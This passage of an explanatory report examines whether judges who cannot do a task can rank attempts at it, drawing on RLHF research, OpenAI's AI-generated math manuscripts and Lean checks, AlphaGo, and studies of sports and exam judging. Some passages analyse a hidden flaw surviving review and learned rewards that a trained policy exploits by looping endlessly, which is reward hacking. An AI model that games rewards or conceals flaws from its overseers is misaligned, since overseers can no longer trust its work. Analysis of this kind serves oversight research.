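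Many websites work this way. HTML, the code that makes up web pages, can carry instructions that harm other visitors, and it is hard to be sure that a given piece is safe. So these websites refuse HTML from their users and accept only a simple notation for things like bold type and links. Users can do less, but the website no longer has to tell harmless HTML from harmful HTML.

Refusing an attempt that she can't check is more awkward for a judge who can only compare attempts. Christiano and colleagues' system dropped any pair that a judge could not compare, so the machine got no training signal to produce clips that were easier to judge. To send an attempt back, a judge would have to rank it below one that she can check. If she did this reliably, training would favour attempts that she can check, but an excellent attempt she can't follow would lose to a mediocre one she can.

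For some properties, almost every serious attempt is hard to check. A program is secure if no input lets an attacker in. Anyone can confirm that a program is insecure by running one working attack, but to establish that it is secure, the judge has to rule out every possible attack. The wedding has the same asymmetry. A good seating plan proves that everyone can be content, but if the planner reports that no such plan exists, computer scientists know of no short proof she could always give. Much of what people want from a powerful system is also that something be absent from every part of it, such as security holes or hidden harm.

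Such claims are even harder to judge when the writer wants to hide a flaw, because he needs only one good hiding place and the judge has to search everywhere. Asking for another attempt may then make things worse, because the judge will reject the programs that look doubtful and keep the one whose flaw she can't see.

A flaw is usually easy to recognise once someone points it out, so an assistant who looks for flaws can help the judge. But the assistant can't establish that none are left just by reporting the ones they find. A fair chance of catching each flaw is still useful to someone who delegates work, though whether it is enough depends on how much damage a missed flaw would do.

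People rarely come across flaws that a judge can't recognise even with help, but this is weak evidence that such flaws are rare, because people would fail to notice them. Cases where the truth eventually comes out provide better evidence. For example, researchers can plant security holes in programs, measure how many hours reviewers of different skill need to confirm them, and settle any dispute by attacking the program.

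### How much skill perfect ranking implies

Even when no flaws are hidden, there is a limit to how well someone who cannot solve a task can rank attempts at it, because ranking them perfectly would require much of the skill she lacks.

Suppose someone has N candidate solutions and can always tell which of two is better. She compares the first with the second, keeps the winner, compares that with the third, and so on. After N − 1 comparisons she has the best one. No method can guarantee this with fewer comparisons, because every other candidate must lose at least once and each comparison has only one loser. So if she can judge this well but still can't solve the task, either her candidates don't include a good solution, there are too many to go through, or she can't carry out the one she picks.

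The assumption is therefore safest when the hard part is finding a solution or carrying it out. Hopper's backflip is hard to carry out, and the wedding planner would need about 10³⁰ comparisons to go through all her plans. In both cases, someone could judge attempts perfectly and still be completely unable to do the task.

Judging isn't easier than doing when the candidates are few and easy to carry out. A chess player usually has about thirty legal moves. Someone who could always tell which of two moves was better could find the best one with about 29 comparisons and play it, and by doing this every turn she would play perfectly. So a person who plays chess badly can't be a perfect judge of moves, although she may be a perfect judge of who has won.

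Random mistakes by the judge weaken this conclusion only gradually. Suppose a judge is right in 90% of the comparisons that involve the best candidate, her mistakes are independent, and she runs a knockout tournament. Each round halves the field, so the best of N candidates has to win log₂ N comparisons in a row, which happens with probability 0.9^(log₂ N).

| Candidates | Comparisons in the whole tournament | Comparisons that the best must win | Chance that it does |
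|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 81% |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 73% |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 35% |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (all the seating plans, if exactly one is best) | About 10³⁰ | 100 | 0.003% |

A person's test results are therefore evidence of how well she can judge. Take a student who gets 25% on questions with four options, which is what she would get by guessing. She can't be ranking pairs of those options with 90% accuracy, because then she could split the options into two pairs, pick the better option in each, compare the two winners, and score about 81%.

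### Yes-or-no questions and their explanations

With two candidates, the tournament is a single comparison. Preferring "yes" to "no" on whether a drug is safe is answering the question, so someone who does no better than a coin toss at the question can do no better at ranking the answers. Leike and colleagues conceded this exception to Assumption 2, but replied that it disappears if the answer must come with an explanation.

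An explanation sometimes makes an answer easier to check. Someone who can't factor a number can't check the bare claim that it is the product of two primes, but they can if they are given the primes. Likewise, a seating plan lets them check the claim that guests can be seated so that everyone is content. NP is defined as the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has an explanation that a checker can verify quickly.

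These explanations work because a false claim can't have one. If a number isn't the product of two primes, nobody can produce two primes that multiply to it. Most explanations don't rule out false claims this way. A layperson who asks why a drug is safe will hear about trials, doses and enzymes, and if she asks someone else why it is dangerous, she may hear an equally convincing explanation.

Suppose a judge sees an answer that is as likely to be right as wrong, and that explanations of right answers convince her 90% of the time. If explanations of wrong answers convince her 10% of the time, an answer that convinces her has a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, chance of being right. If they convince her 80% of the time, that chance falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. She recognises sound explanations equally well in both cases, but the unsound ones are more convincing in the second.

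So the reply holds only if wrong answers tend to come with visibly worse explanations. Leike and colleagues instead argued that evaluating an explanation is "typically easier than producing it", which is a claim about effort. A judge can evaluate a persuasive wrong explanation with very little effort and still misjudge it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The reply should work well in mathematics, where an open conjecture is a yes-or-no question, a proof is the explanation, and exact rules determine which steps are valid. Even so, when OpenAI submitted attempts at a set of research-level problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

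On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related results, produced largely by an unreleased model. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and many of the proofs came with a second version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a computer confirms that every step follows from the earlier ones and the stated assumptions, so the confidence of the manuscript's prose doesn't affect the outcome of the check.

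About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release of mathematical manuscripts have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, and people found some almost immediately. Within a day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*).

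That makes 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, but this counts only the problems found so far and is a poor guide to how many there are. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the proofs without a Lean version, which are more than half.

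A wrong sign deep inside a long argument is a modest, probably unintended example of a convincing wrong explanation, since the proof can look finished and still fail. A correct proof can also look terrible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. Another mathematician said a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it (Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)). These experts were reacting to the writing. A mathematician who ranked two such manuscripts by how well she could follow them might easily put the wrong one first.

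Lean removes much of this difficulty. According to Mint, OpenAI said that its model needed 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 to translate and verify the solution. Checking, including translation, took about a fifth as long as finding the solution. Assumption 2 predicts this gap, though here a machine did both jobs.

People still have to judge whether Lean code is about the right thing. In October, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team showed that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the proof in the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different ones. The Lean version of the disproof of the Exponential Time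 Hypothesis establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper, according to Root.cz, but the bound is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

Some formal proofs are also too long for people to read. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a mathematician's claim that Anthropic's models have proved a generalised form of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Anthropic also published a claimed proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, noting that "No human mathematician has checked the proof". NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that the company did run the proof through a second, independently written checking program, which guards against a fault in Lean.

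If the checking programs work, nobody has to read the millions of steps. Someone only has to compare the theorem in the code, and the definitions behind it, with the theorem in the paper. This is far less work, but it requires understanding the theorem. A layperson can see that Lean accepted a file, but not whether the file proves the Riemann hypothesis or something trivial under the same name. Few other subjects have anything like Lean. No program can confirm, for example, that each step in the case for a drug or a business plan follows from the one before.

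### Better and good enough

Comparing two attempts shows which is better, but not whether either is good enough. Someone who wants to build on a theorem or install a program needs to know the second, and a judge can be much better at one of these judgments than at the other.

Suppose program A has three security holes and program B has one. A reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each hole, independently of the others. She prefers the program in which she found fewer holes and tosses a coin to break ties. She will find more holes in A 69% of the time, the same number in both 25% of the time, and more in B 6% of the time, so she ranks the programs correctly about 81% of the time. But half the time she finds nothing wrong with B and may pass it as secure. A more careful reviewer, who has a 90% chance of finding each hole, ranks the programs correctly about 99% of the time but still misses the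 hole in B 10% of the time.

More comparisons don't close this gap. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. The scores have no natural zero, and the highest may belong to the least bad of a bad set. Researchers can supply a zero by including something familiar in the comparisons, such as the software a company already uses or the option of installing nothing. If a judge prefers the new program to nothing, she has said that it is good enough. But to be right, she has to know whether the holes she hasn't found make the program worse than having none, and she can't learn that from finding fewer holes in B than in A.

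For training, a ranking is often enough. Hopper needs only a direction in which to improve, and a judge who picks the better of two falls provides one. Another of OpenAI's results is a claimed proof, 1,147 pages long, that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a piece of rigorous mathematics. According to Hindustan Times, the five physicists looking after it "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before they release it, so knowing that it is better than the model's previous attempt would not help them.

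## Can a judge rank unfinished behaviour without knowing the best way to finish?

Someone who cannot do a task has the best chance of ranking attempts at it after they end, when she can see whether a delivery van reached its destination or who won a chess game. But many training methods show the judge only a segment of each attempt, which usually stops before the outcome. To rank two segments, she may have to judge how each attempt was likely to end, which can take knowledge she lacks.

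### Partial return and regret

Christiano and colleagues' formula assumes that judges compare segments by *partial return*, the total reward within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare *regret*, which is how much worse a segment leaves things than the best possible behaviour from the same starting point would.

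Write R for the partial return and V(s) for the most reward that anyone could still collect from position s onwards. If luck plays no part, then

regret = V(start) − [R + V(end)].

Suppose a van is 10 steps from its goal and each step has a reward of −1, so V(start) is −10. In segment A it takes three steps towards the goal, and in segment B it takes three steps away.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
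|---|---|---|
| Partial return, R | −3 | −3 |
| Steps still needed at the end | 7 | 13 |
| Best possible total, R + V(end) | −10 | −16 |
| Regret | 0 | 6 |

Both models put the difference between the two segments into the Bradley-Terry formula. The partial returns are equal, so the partial-return model predicts that half of all judges will prefer the van that drives the wrong way. The regret model predicts that 99.8% will prefer segment A.

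The partial return model can also rank the worse segment higher. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because the scrape has already lowered the second car's return, while the coming crash hasn't yet affected the first's. In chess or Go, where the only reward comes at the end, every unfinished segment has the same partial return, whether it contains a brilliant move or a blunder.

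The two models rank finished attempts the same way if the attempts start from the same position and luck plays no part. No reward remains to be collected at the end, and V(start) is the same for both attempts, so the attempt with more reward also has less regret. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories partly because researchers who simulate a judge on short segments have to choose between the models.

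### How much of the solution the judge must know

To rank by regret, a judge has to know how good each position is, which is part of what a solver knows. Knox and colleagues acknowledged that their model assumes people can tell optimal segments from suboptimal ones, and that this will be less true where people have less expertise.

To rank segments of a single step, the judge would need to know almost everything about the best way to finish. As with chess moves, someone who can always pick the better of two steps can find the best one. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna et al., 2023) uses this fact. It assumes that judges rank by regret and trains a policy directly on their comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning, because the comparisons already contain the information about which actions are best.

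A judge can know which position is better without knowing how to reach it. The people judging Hopper could rank half-finished flips without knowing the joint commands that produced them.

She may also learn some of what she needs from the segments themselves. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret, on the grounds that a person who watches a segment can extrapolate slightly beyond its end. That is reasonable for a falling robot, whose next second is easy to imagine, but less so for a half-written proof.

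Being nearer the goal also doesn't always mean having fewer steps left. Suppose the van can turn into an alley three steps long. The judge believes the alley leads through and that its far end is only 4 steps from the goal. But it is a dead end, so from there the van would have to come back and would need 13 steps. She will therefore prefer a segment in which the van enters the alley to one in which it drives three steps along the correct road.

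This mistake might do less damage than expected. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies judges who add the future reward they expect to the reward they see in a segment. It shows that a program can still infer the goals of people who choose this way, whatever they believe about the future.

The judge's false belief about the alley cancels out over a round trip. If each step has a reward of −1, a segment can be scored by adding its reward to the change in the judge's estimate of the reward still to come. Entering the alley scores +3, because it takes 3 steps but seems to bring the van 6 steps closer to the goal. Three steps along the correct road score 0. Driving back out of the alley scores −9, because it takes another 3 steps and loses the 6 the van seemed to have gained. The round trip scores −6, which is the total reward of its six wasted steps. A policy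 that learns from whole attempts will therefore avoid the alley, even though the judge prefers the segment that enters it.

But this works only if her belief stays the same. If she sees the dead end and corrects herself, she will score the drive back out at 0, since it loses 3 points for the driving and gains 3 for bringing the van 3 steps closer. Her earlier comparisons still give +3 for entering, so the round trip scores +3. A van trained on all of her comparisons could then raise its score by repeatedly driving in and out of the alley. Someone who learns about the task while judging it can therefore give a machine worse information than someone who is wrong throughout.

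### What people compared in an experiment

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who judged the driving of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the trip. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Some squares held coins, which earned $1, or roadblocks, which cost $1. Each participant learned these rules, drove the van on practice maps and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments.

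The researchers designed the task so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would be hard to find from most squares. So the participants were somewhat like judges who understand the goal but can't fully solve the task.

Knox and colleagues compared the models by their average penalty across 1,812 answers, calculated with the same kind of loss used to train a reward model.

| Model | Average penalty | Typical probability given to the participant's answer |
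|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret described people's preferences better, but neither model predicted their answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more (a correlation of at least 0.3). This is more direct evidence that they looked beyond the reward inside the segment, though they did so far from perfectly.

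These results come from a select group. Of 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 for poor scores on a test of the rules. They also excluded 35 of the 85 who passed (41%) for preferring, at least once, a segment in which the van hit a sheep, the worst thing on the map, to one in which it didn't. The exclusions make sense in a study of how people form preferences, but they removed many of the judges whose ability was most in doubt.

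The choice of model also affected what a machine learned from the answers. With the first 1,437 comparisons, policies trained under the regret model were always close to optimal, while those trained under the partial return model did worse than driving at random. Knox and colleagues then added 375 comparisons of pairs chosen to help the partial return model. After that, both models led to near-optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more. With fewer, the regret model did so more often.

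### When the program assumes the wrong model

If people rank more by regret than by partial return, it is surprising that systems built on partial return work at all. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed that the reward model in such a system ends up estimating the *optimal advantage* of each step, which is the step's regret with a minus sign. The best step from any position gets 0, and every other step gets a negative number.

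In the van example, the true reward is −1 for every step. The reward model instead learns 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. A policy trained on these rewards still drives to the goal, and it can learn faster because it can see from each step's reward whether the step was right. With the true reward, it has to complete trips to find this out. Knox and colleagues confirmed in simulations that learners needed less practice with the estimated advantage than with the true reward.

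Comparing segments of equal length is risky because it reveals only the difference between their scores. Suppose the reward model learns +2 for a step towards the goal and 0 for a step away. Segment A now scores 6 and segment B scores 0, so the gap is still 6 and the numbers fit the judge's answers just as well. But even though the judge ranked every pair correctly, a van trained on these rewards will drive back and forth for ever, because each round trip earns 2 and reaching the goal would end the trip.

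Knox and colleagues tested how often this matters in 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grids, with a programmed judge. They compared policies that treated the learned numbers as rewards with policies that took the highest-scoring step from each position. The two differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better by checking whether the best loop, a path that returns to its starting point, had a positive or negative total.

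Designers can reduce the problem by extending the segments past the end of the task and setting the reward there to zero, which gives the scale a reference point. They can also make every attempt the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did, so that a policy gains nothing by avoiding the end. Knox and colleagues concluded that assuming the wrong model is often tolerable but still frequently gives a policy an arbitrary tendency to finish too early or not at all.

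### Teaching people to follow a model

Researchers can also keep the preference model as it is and try to get people to judge in the way it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this with the delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

In the first experiment, 39 of the 124 participants saw the partial return of each segment, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but each kind moved people's choices significantly towards the corresponding model. This shows that people will use such information if they have it, but a designer who could calculate the regret of every segment would not need a judge.

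In the second experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group to calculate regret and another to calculate partial return, with ten people in each group. Both groups followed their model more closely than an untrained group did. The regret group's comparisons also produced better policies, while the partial return group's produced worse ones.

The researchers then trained new groups on the delivery map and asked them to judge a spaceship's behaviour on a different map with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret made no significant difference to people's choices. Those trained in regret found it harder to concentrate and to follow the model, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect they were tired. There may also have been little left to gain, because even the untrained group's choices fitted regret better than the choices of the group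 trained in partial return fitted partial return.

The easiest method was to change only the question, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but the difference could have been chance. The wording can direct a judge's attention to the future of an attempt, but she needs other knowledge to work out which positions are promising. The participants in all these experiments had that knowledge because they had learned the rewards and the rules of movement.

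### Good play that looks bad halfway

Judges are most likely to misjudge a segment when a good attempt has to get worse before it gets better. In Légal's mate, a chess trap, White takes a pawn with a knight and leaves the queen undefended. If Black takes the queen, White delivers checkmate two moves later. If the segment ends when Black takes the queen, a novice who counts pieces will rank it below almost any quiet move, because White has just lost the strongest piece.

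The judge can't fix this by learning to rate sacrifices highly, because the same move is sometimes a blunder. If Black has a knight that can take White's knight, White has lost a piece for nothing. To tell the two cases apart, she has to find Black's best reply, which means solving the position.

Even professionals can face this difficulty. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, which it went on to win, AlphaGo placed a stone in a largely open area on the right side of the board. One of the match commentators checked his screens for a mistake, then called it "an original move", according to Google Arts & Culture. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, thought the move odd at first but came to find it beautiful, and said he had never seen a human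 play it.

Nobody asked these experts to compare move 37 with an alternative, so their surprise isn't a measured ranking error. But if they'd had only a few seconds to choose, they might well have preferred a conventional move. Fan Hui's change of mind suggests that experts can sometimes recognise the value of a move like 37 if they have time to think, but judges who give an answer every three to five seconds don't have that time.

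Experts also misread whole positions. Towards the end of the first game, the commentator Michael Redmond, who held the highest professional rank, said it was still "very close". Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was shaking his head because he knew AlphaGo was winning, and Lee soon resigned, according to Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*. But in the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, professional commentators did identify its move 79 as a mistake, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016).

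Movements that look bad can be effective in robotics too. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which five volunteers compared segments of robot behaviour, with each segment's total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the segment with the lower total because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. The paper gives an example of this but no error rate. The volunteers' preference may also have been reasonable, since people sometimes want a robot to move gracefully and the reward formula may leave that out.

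### Segments or whole attempts?

A judge who sees whole attempts doesn't have to guess how they will end, although even a finished attempt may not show her all the facts. Watching whole attempts also takes far more time. If each attempt lasts five minutes, she needs ten minutes to watch one pair. In that time, she could compare between 120 and 200 pairs of short clips if she worked at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

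Many of those answers may be of little use. A short clip can leave out what the judge needs to make sense of it, which may be why judges had trouble with Qbert. Two short clips also often differ very little. When people compared videos of simulated robots in experiments for *S-EPOA* (2024), their answers matched the true ranking less often when the two clips were closer in reward.

Judging whole attempts has the opposite weakness, because the result doesn't show which part mattered. AlphaGo's win in the second game doesn't prove that move 37 was good, because a player can win despite a bad move. To learn the value of a single move from results alone, a program needs many games with that move and many without it.

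Ranking by outcome reveals even less when luck is involved. Suppose a machine can take a bet that wins $11 or loses $10 with equal probability. The bet is worth taking, because it gains 50 cents on average. A judge who always ranks by outcome will put a win above not betting, and not betting above a loss. She would give the same ranking if the prize were $9, which would make the bet a bad one, so the machine can't learn from her rankings whether to bet. Knox and colleagues' full definition of regret avoids this problem by using the average result of each action, which requires the judge to know the odds. Under that definition, a good bet has no regret even when it loses.

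The distinction between the two models mostly disappears in chatbot training, because judges usually compare complete replies and the training treats each reply as a single step. It would matter again if judges ranked replies in the middle of a long conversation, where a reply that asks the user a question can look less helpful than an immediate answer and still lead to a better result.

A designer can also let the machine continue from the end of each segment until the task is over, then show the judge both results. The judge can rank these without knowing the best way to finish, but they depend on the machine's current skill. If it can't yet deliver the checkmate in Légal's trap, it will lose after giving up its queen, and the judge's ranking will teach it to keep the queen.

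## Do people who cannot perform a skill judge it well?

A judge ranking unfinished attempts often has to predict how they will end. Psychologists have tested how well people can do this in sport, and whether having played the game helps. Education researchers have run a similar test in mathematics, where some of the judges could not have answered the exam question.

### Predicting a free throw

In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed videos of a professional taking free throws to 30 men: ten players from the Italian professional league, five coaches, five sports journalists, and ten students who had never played basketball. Half of the shots went in. Each video stopped at one of ten points, between 0.4 and 1.6 seconds after it began, and the men answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". A prediction was correct if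 it matched the shot's outcome, so correctness didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right, if a coin toss replaced "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 81% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 63% |
| Students | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 65% |

The last column is an estimate adjusted for how willing each group was to guess. The coaches and journalists watched basketball for about eight hours a week, roughly as long as the players trained, yet they predicted no better than the students. If anything, they guessed more often and were wrong more often, though that difference could be due to chance.

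The players' advantage over the others was largest while the ball was still in the shooter's hands, so they seem to have judged the shot from his body. At the moment of release, the only joint angle that still differed between hits and misses was that of his little finger. In a second experiment, as the men watched shots, Aglioti and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse to each man's brain and measured the response in a muscle that moves the little finger. At the moment of release, the players' muscles responded more strongly to misses than to hits, while the other men's showed no such difference.

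The players' advantage shrank as the ball travelled. At the last two stopping points, when the ball was very close to the basket, the coaches, journalists and students made almost no mistakes either.

The experiment separates doing from watching imperfectly, because the coaches had also been players, and had stopped about nine years earlier on average. The professionals also have to predict other people's shots in every game, so they had practised predicting shots as well as taking them.

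Being able to perform a skill may also bias a judge. *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* describes later studies in which players beat novices only at predicting successful shots. In one, players did worse than novices at predicting their own misses. Such players make a systematic error because they expect the ball to go in. This bias can't explain the players' success in the 2008 experiment, since always answering "in" would have been wrong half the time.

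Better evidence that performing a movement helps people perceive it comes from an experiment by Casile and Giese, which Raab and Araújo (2019) describe in *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations*. Blindfolded volunteers learned an awkward way of walking, with their arms out of step with their legs. Afterwards they were better at recognising this walk in displays of moving dots, although they had never watched themselves do it. Those who learned the walk best also recognised it best. But recognising a movement is easier than saying which of two people performs it better.

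### Gymnastics judges who cannot vault

Experience as a referee was the best predictor of officials' performance in handball, ice hockey and trampolining when Pizzera and Markus Raab tested the common belief that officials need to have played their sport. They studied 370 officials from these sports and soccer, relating measures of performance to experience of playing, watching and officiating. In *The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating*, Pizzera (2015) illustrates the belief with a remark by the German national handball coach Heiner Brand, who said after a match in 2009 that only a referee who had played the game could have seen a particular incident. Pizzera and Raab concluded that future officials should start officiating early in some sports, but play or watch first in others.

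These are correlations, and better referees may stay in the job longer. Experience may also improve something other than perceptual skill. For example, soccer referees tend to be more lenient towards the home team, and Pizzera cites research in which this leniency declined with experience, up to about 16 years.

Studies of gymnastics come closer to the question because they separate judges who can perform the exact skill from judges who can't. In 2012, Pizzera had 58 judges rate videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. The judges who could perform it themselves were better at rating the gymnasts. Raab and Araújo explain that this advantage came from experience of that particular skill. A judge's general experience of doing, watching or judging gymnastics didn't help predict how well she rated it.

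A later study, *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges* (2018), didn't find this advantage for the vault, in which a gymnast runs up, pushes off a raised table with her hands and lands on the other side. Pizzera and colleagues had 35 judges rate 21 gymnasts. Judges with a higher licence did better than those with a lower one, but judges who could do the vault did no better than those who couldn't. Being able to vault did affect where judges looked, and those who could do it watched the gymnasts much as highly licensed judges did, but looked more at the feet. With only 35 judges, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

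*Judging Performance in Gymnastics* (Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas, 2012) compared experience of judging a skill with experience of performing it. The study recruited 23 licensed judges with about eight years' experience, none of whom had ever been able to do a handspring over the vault, and 23 sports students who could do one but had no training as judges and didn't know the scoring rules. Both groups saw three examples with typical scores, then scored the same 20 vaults from 0 to 8.

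The two groups put the vaults in much the same order, with a correlation of .87, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that the two rankings agree on a share of pairs equal to

½ + arcsin(r)/π.

A correlation of .87 corresponds to agreement on the order of 84% of pairs. The people who had never managed the vault therefore ranked attempts at it much like the people who could do it.

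The judges and students seem to have scored the gymnasts in different ways. Heinen and colleagues measured the gymnasts' movements on film. Nine measurements of particular moments, such as the speed at take-off and the angle at which the hands met the table, accounted for 68% of the variation in the judges' scores. The same measurements accounted for 41% of the variation in the students' scores, which could have been due to chance. The students' scores instead correlated with how closely the whole movement resembled a model handspring.

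Every group in this study had experience of either vaulting or judging, so the results don't show how well someone with neither would do. The study also had no independent standard, such as whether a ball goes through the hoop, because the quality of a vault is defined by scoring rules that people have to apply. The agreement between the groups is reassuring mainly because they looked at different things, which makes it less likely that they made the same mistake.

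### Comparing instead of marking

The students and the licensed judges ranked the vaults alike, but the students' scores averaged about one point lower. If a judge had scored one gymnast and a student had scored a slightly better one, the better gymnast might well have received the lower score. Schools have the same problem when a strict teacher marks one essay and a generous teacher marks another.

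Asking for comparisons avoids it. Suppose the mark that a judge would give a script (a student's written answer) is

mark = q + g + a + e,

where q is the script's true quality, g is the judge's generosity, a is what its appearance adds and e is a random error. When the same judge compares two scripts, only the difference matters:

(q₁ − q₂) + (a₁ − a₂) + (e₁ − e₂).

A judge's strictness doesn't affect how she ranks two scripts, even if she has become stricter since the morning, as long as she treats both alike. Random errors remain, but they tend to average out over many comparisons and judges.

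Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the effect of appearance. If every judge is impressed by neat handwriting, the extra comparisons will only establish more firmly which script is neater.

The idea of turning comparisons into a scale is much older than its use in schools. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment in 1927. He supposed that the same object makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and that these impressions follow a bell curve. A judge prefers whichever object makes the stronger impression at that moment. If objects 1 and 2 have typical values q₁ and q₂, the probability that she prefers the first is

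P(1 ≻ 2) = Φ((q₁ − q₂)/σ),

where σ is the spread of the difference between the two impressions and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the typical values differ by one σ, she prefers the better object 84% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues used to train Hopper, replaces the bell curve with a similar curve that is easier to calculate.

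Thurstone's formula describes how people compare work, but the claim that they compare better than they mark rests on experiments. In 2015, Jones and Wheadon reported an exercise in which students assessed one another's work without marking criteria. The results were acceptably reliable and valid when the students compared pairs, but poor when they judged each piece on its own.

### Ranking mathematics without knowing any calculus

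The study closest to the question of this report used comparisons throughout. Jones and Alcock (2014), in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, gave first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University 15 minutes to describe a function of two variables on one side of paper. They had to explain, among other things, where the function is continuous, meaning that its value doesn't suddenly jump. Three groups then saw pairs of these scripts and said which one showed the better conceptual understanding:

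- 11 lecturers and 9 postgraduates in mathematics, as experts
- 193 of the first-year students themselves
- 9 postgraduates in social science who had never studied calculus, as novices

Jones and Alcock analysed 168 scripts. They split the expert group and the student group in half and used 1,217 comparisons from each half, the same number as from the novices. Each script therefore appeared in about 14 comparisons from each half and about 14 from the novices. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the earlier formula to Jones and Alcock's correlations.

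| Rankings | Correlation | Estimated share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| One half of the experts and the other half | .86 | 83% |
| One half of the students and the other half | .72 | 76% |
| All students and all experts | .77 | 78% |
| Novices and all experts | .64 | 72% |

The novices did better than Jones and Alcock had expected of people who couldn't follow the mathematics. In interviews, the novices justified their choices only by presentation. One admitted not really understanding the maths but preferred a script whose diagrams made the writer's aim clearer. Experts mentioned presentation too, but also caught false statements, such as a claim that a function was continuous everywhere.

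Length may explain part of the novices' success. The size of the scanned file, a crude measure of how much a student had written, correlated .45 with both the novices' and the experts' rankings. But if length were the only thing the two rankings had in common, the correlation between them would be only about .45 × .45, or .20. The rest of the correlation must come from other things novices can see, such as layout, good diagrams and clear sentences, which students who understand the subject presumably produce more often.

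Such clues are useful only while they correlate with understanding. These students were trying to show mathematicians what they knew. If they had known that nine social scientists would rank their work, some might have spent the 15 minutes drawing neater diagrams.

The students had a different weakness as judges. One complained that at least half of the scripts she had read wrongly called the function continuous everywhere, and that the people who believed this would probably mark down her correct answer. Self-interest also produced errors unrelated to ability. The software accidentally showed some students their own script, and in all 29 cases they preferred it to the other one. Jones and Alcock removed these comparisons from the analysis.

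### The novices were the most consistent

Researchers who use comparative judgement usually report its reliability. One common measure, split-halves reliability, is the correlation between the rankings of two separate groups of judges. Another, scale separation reliability, needs only one group and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the spread in scores reflects stable differences rather than noise.

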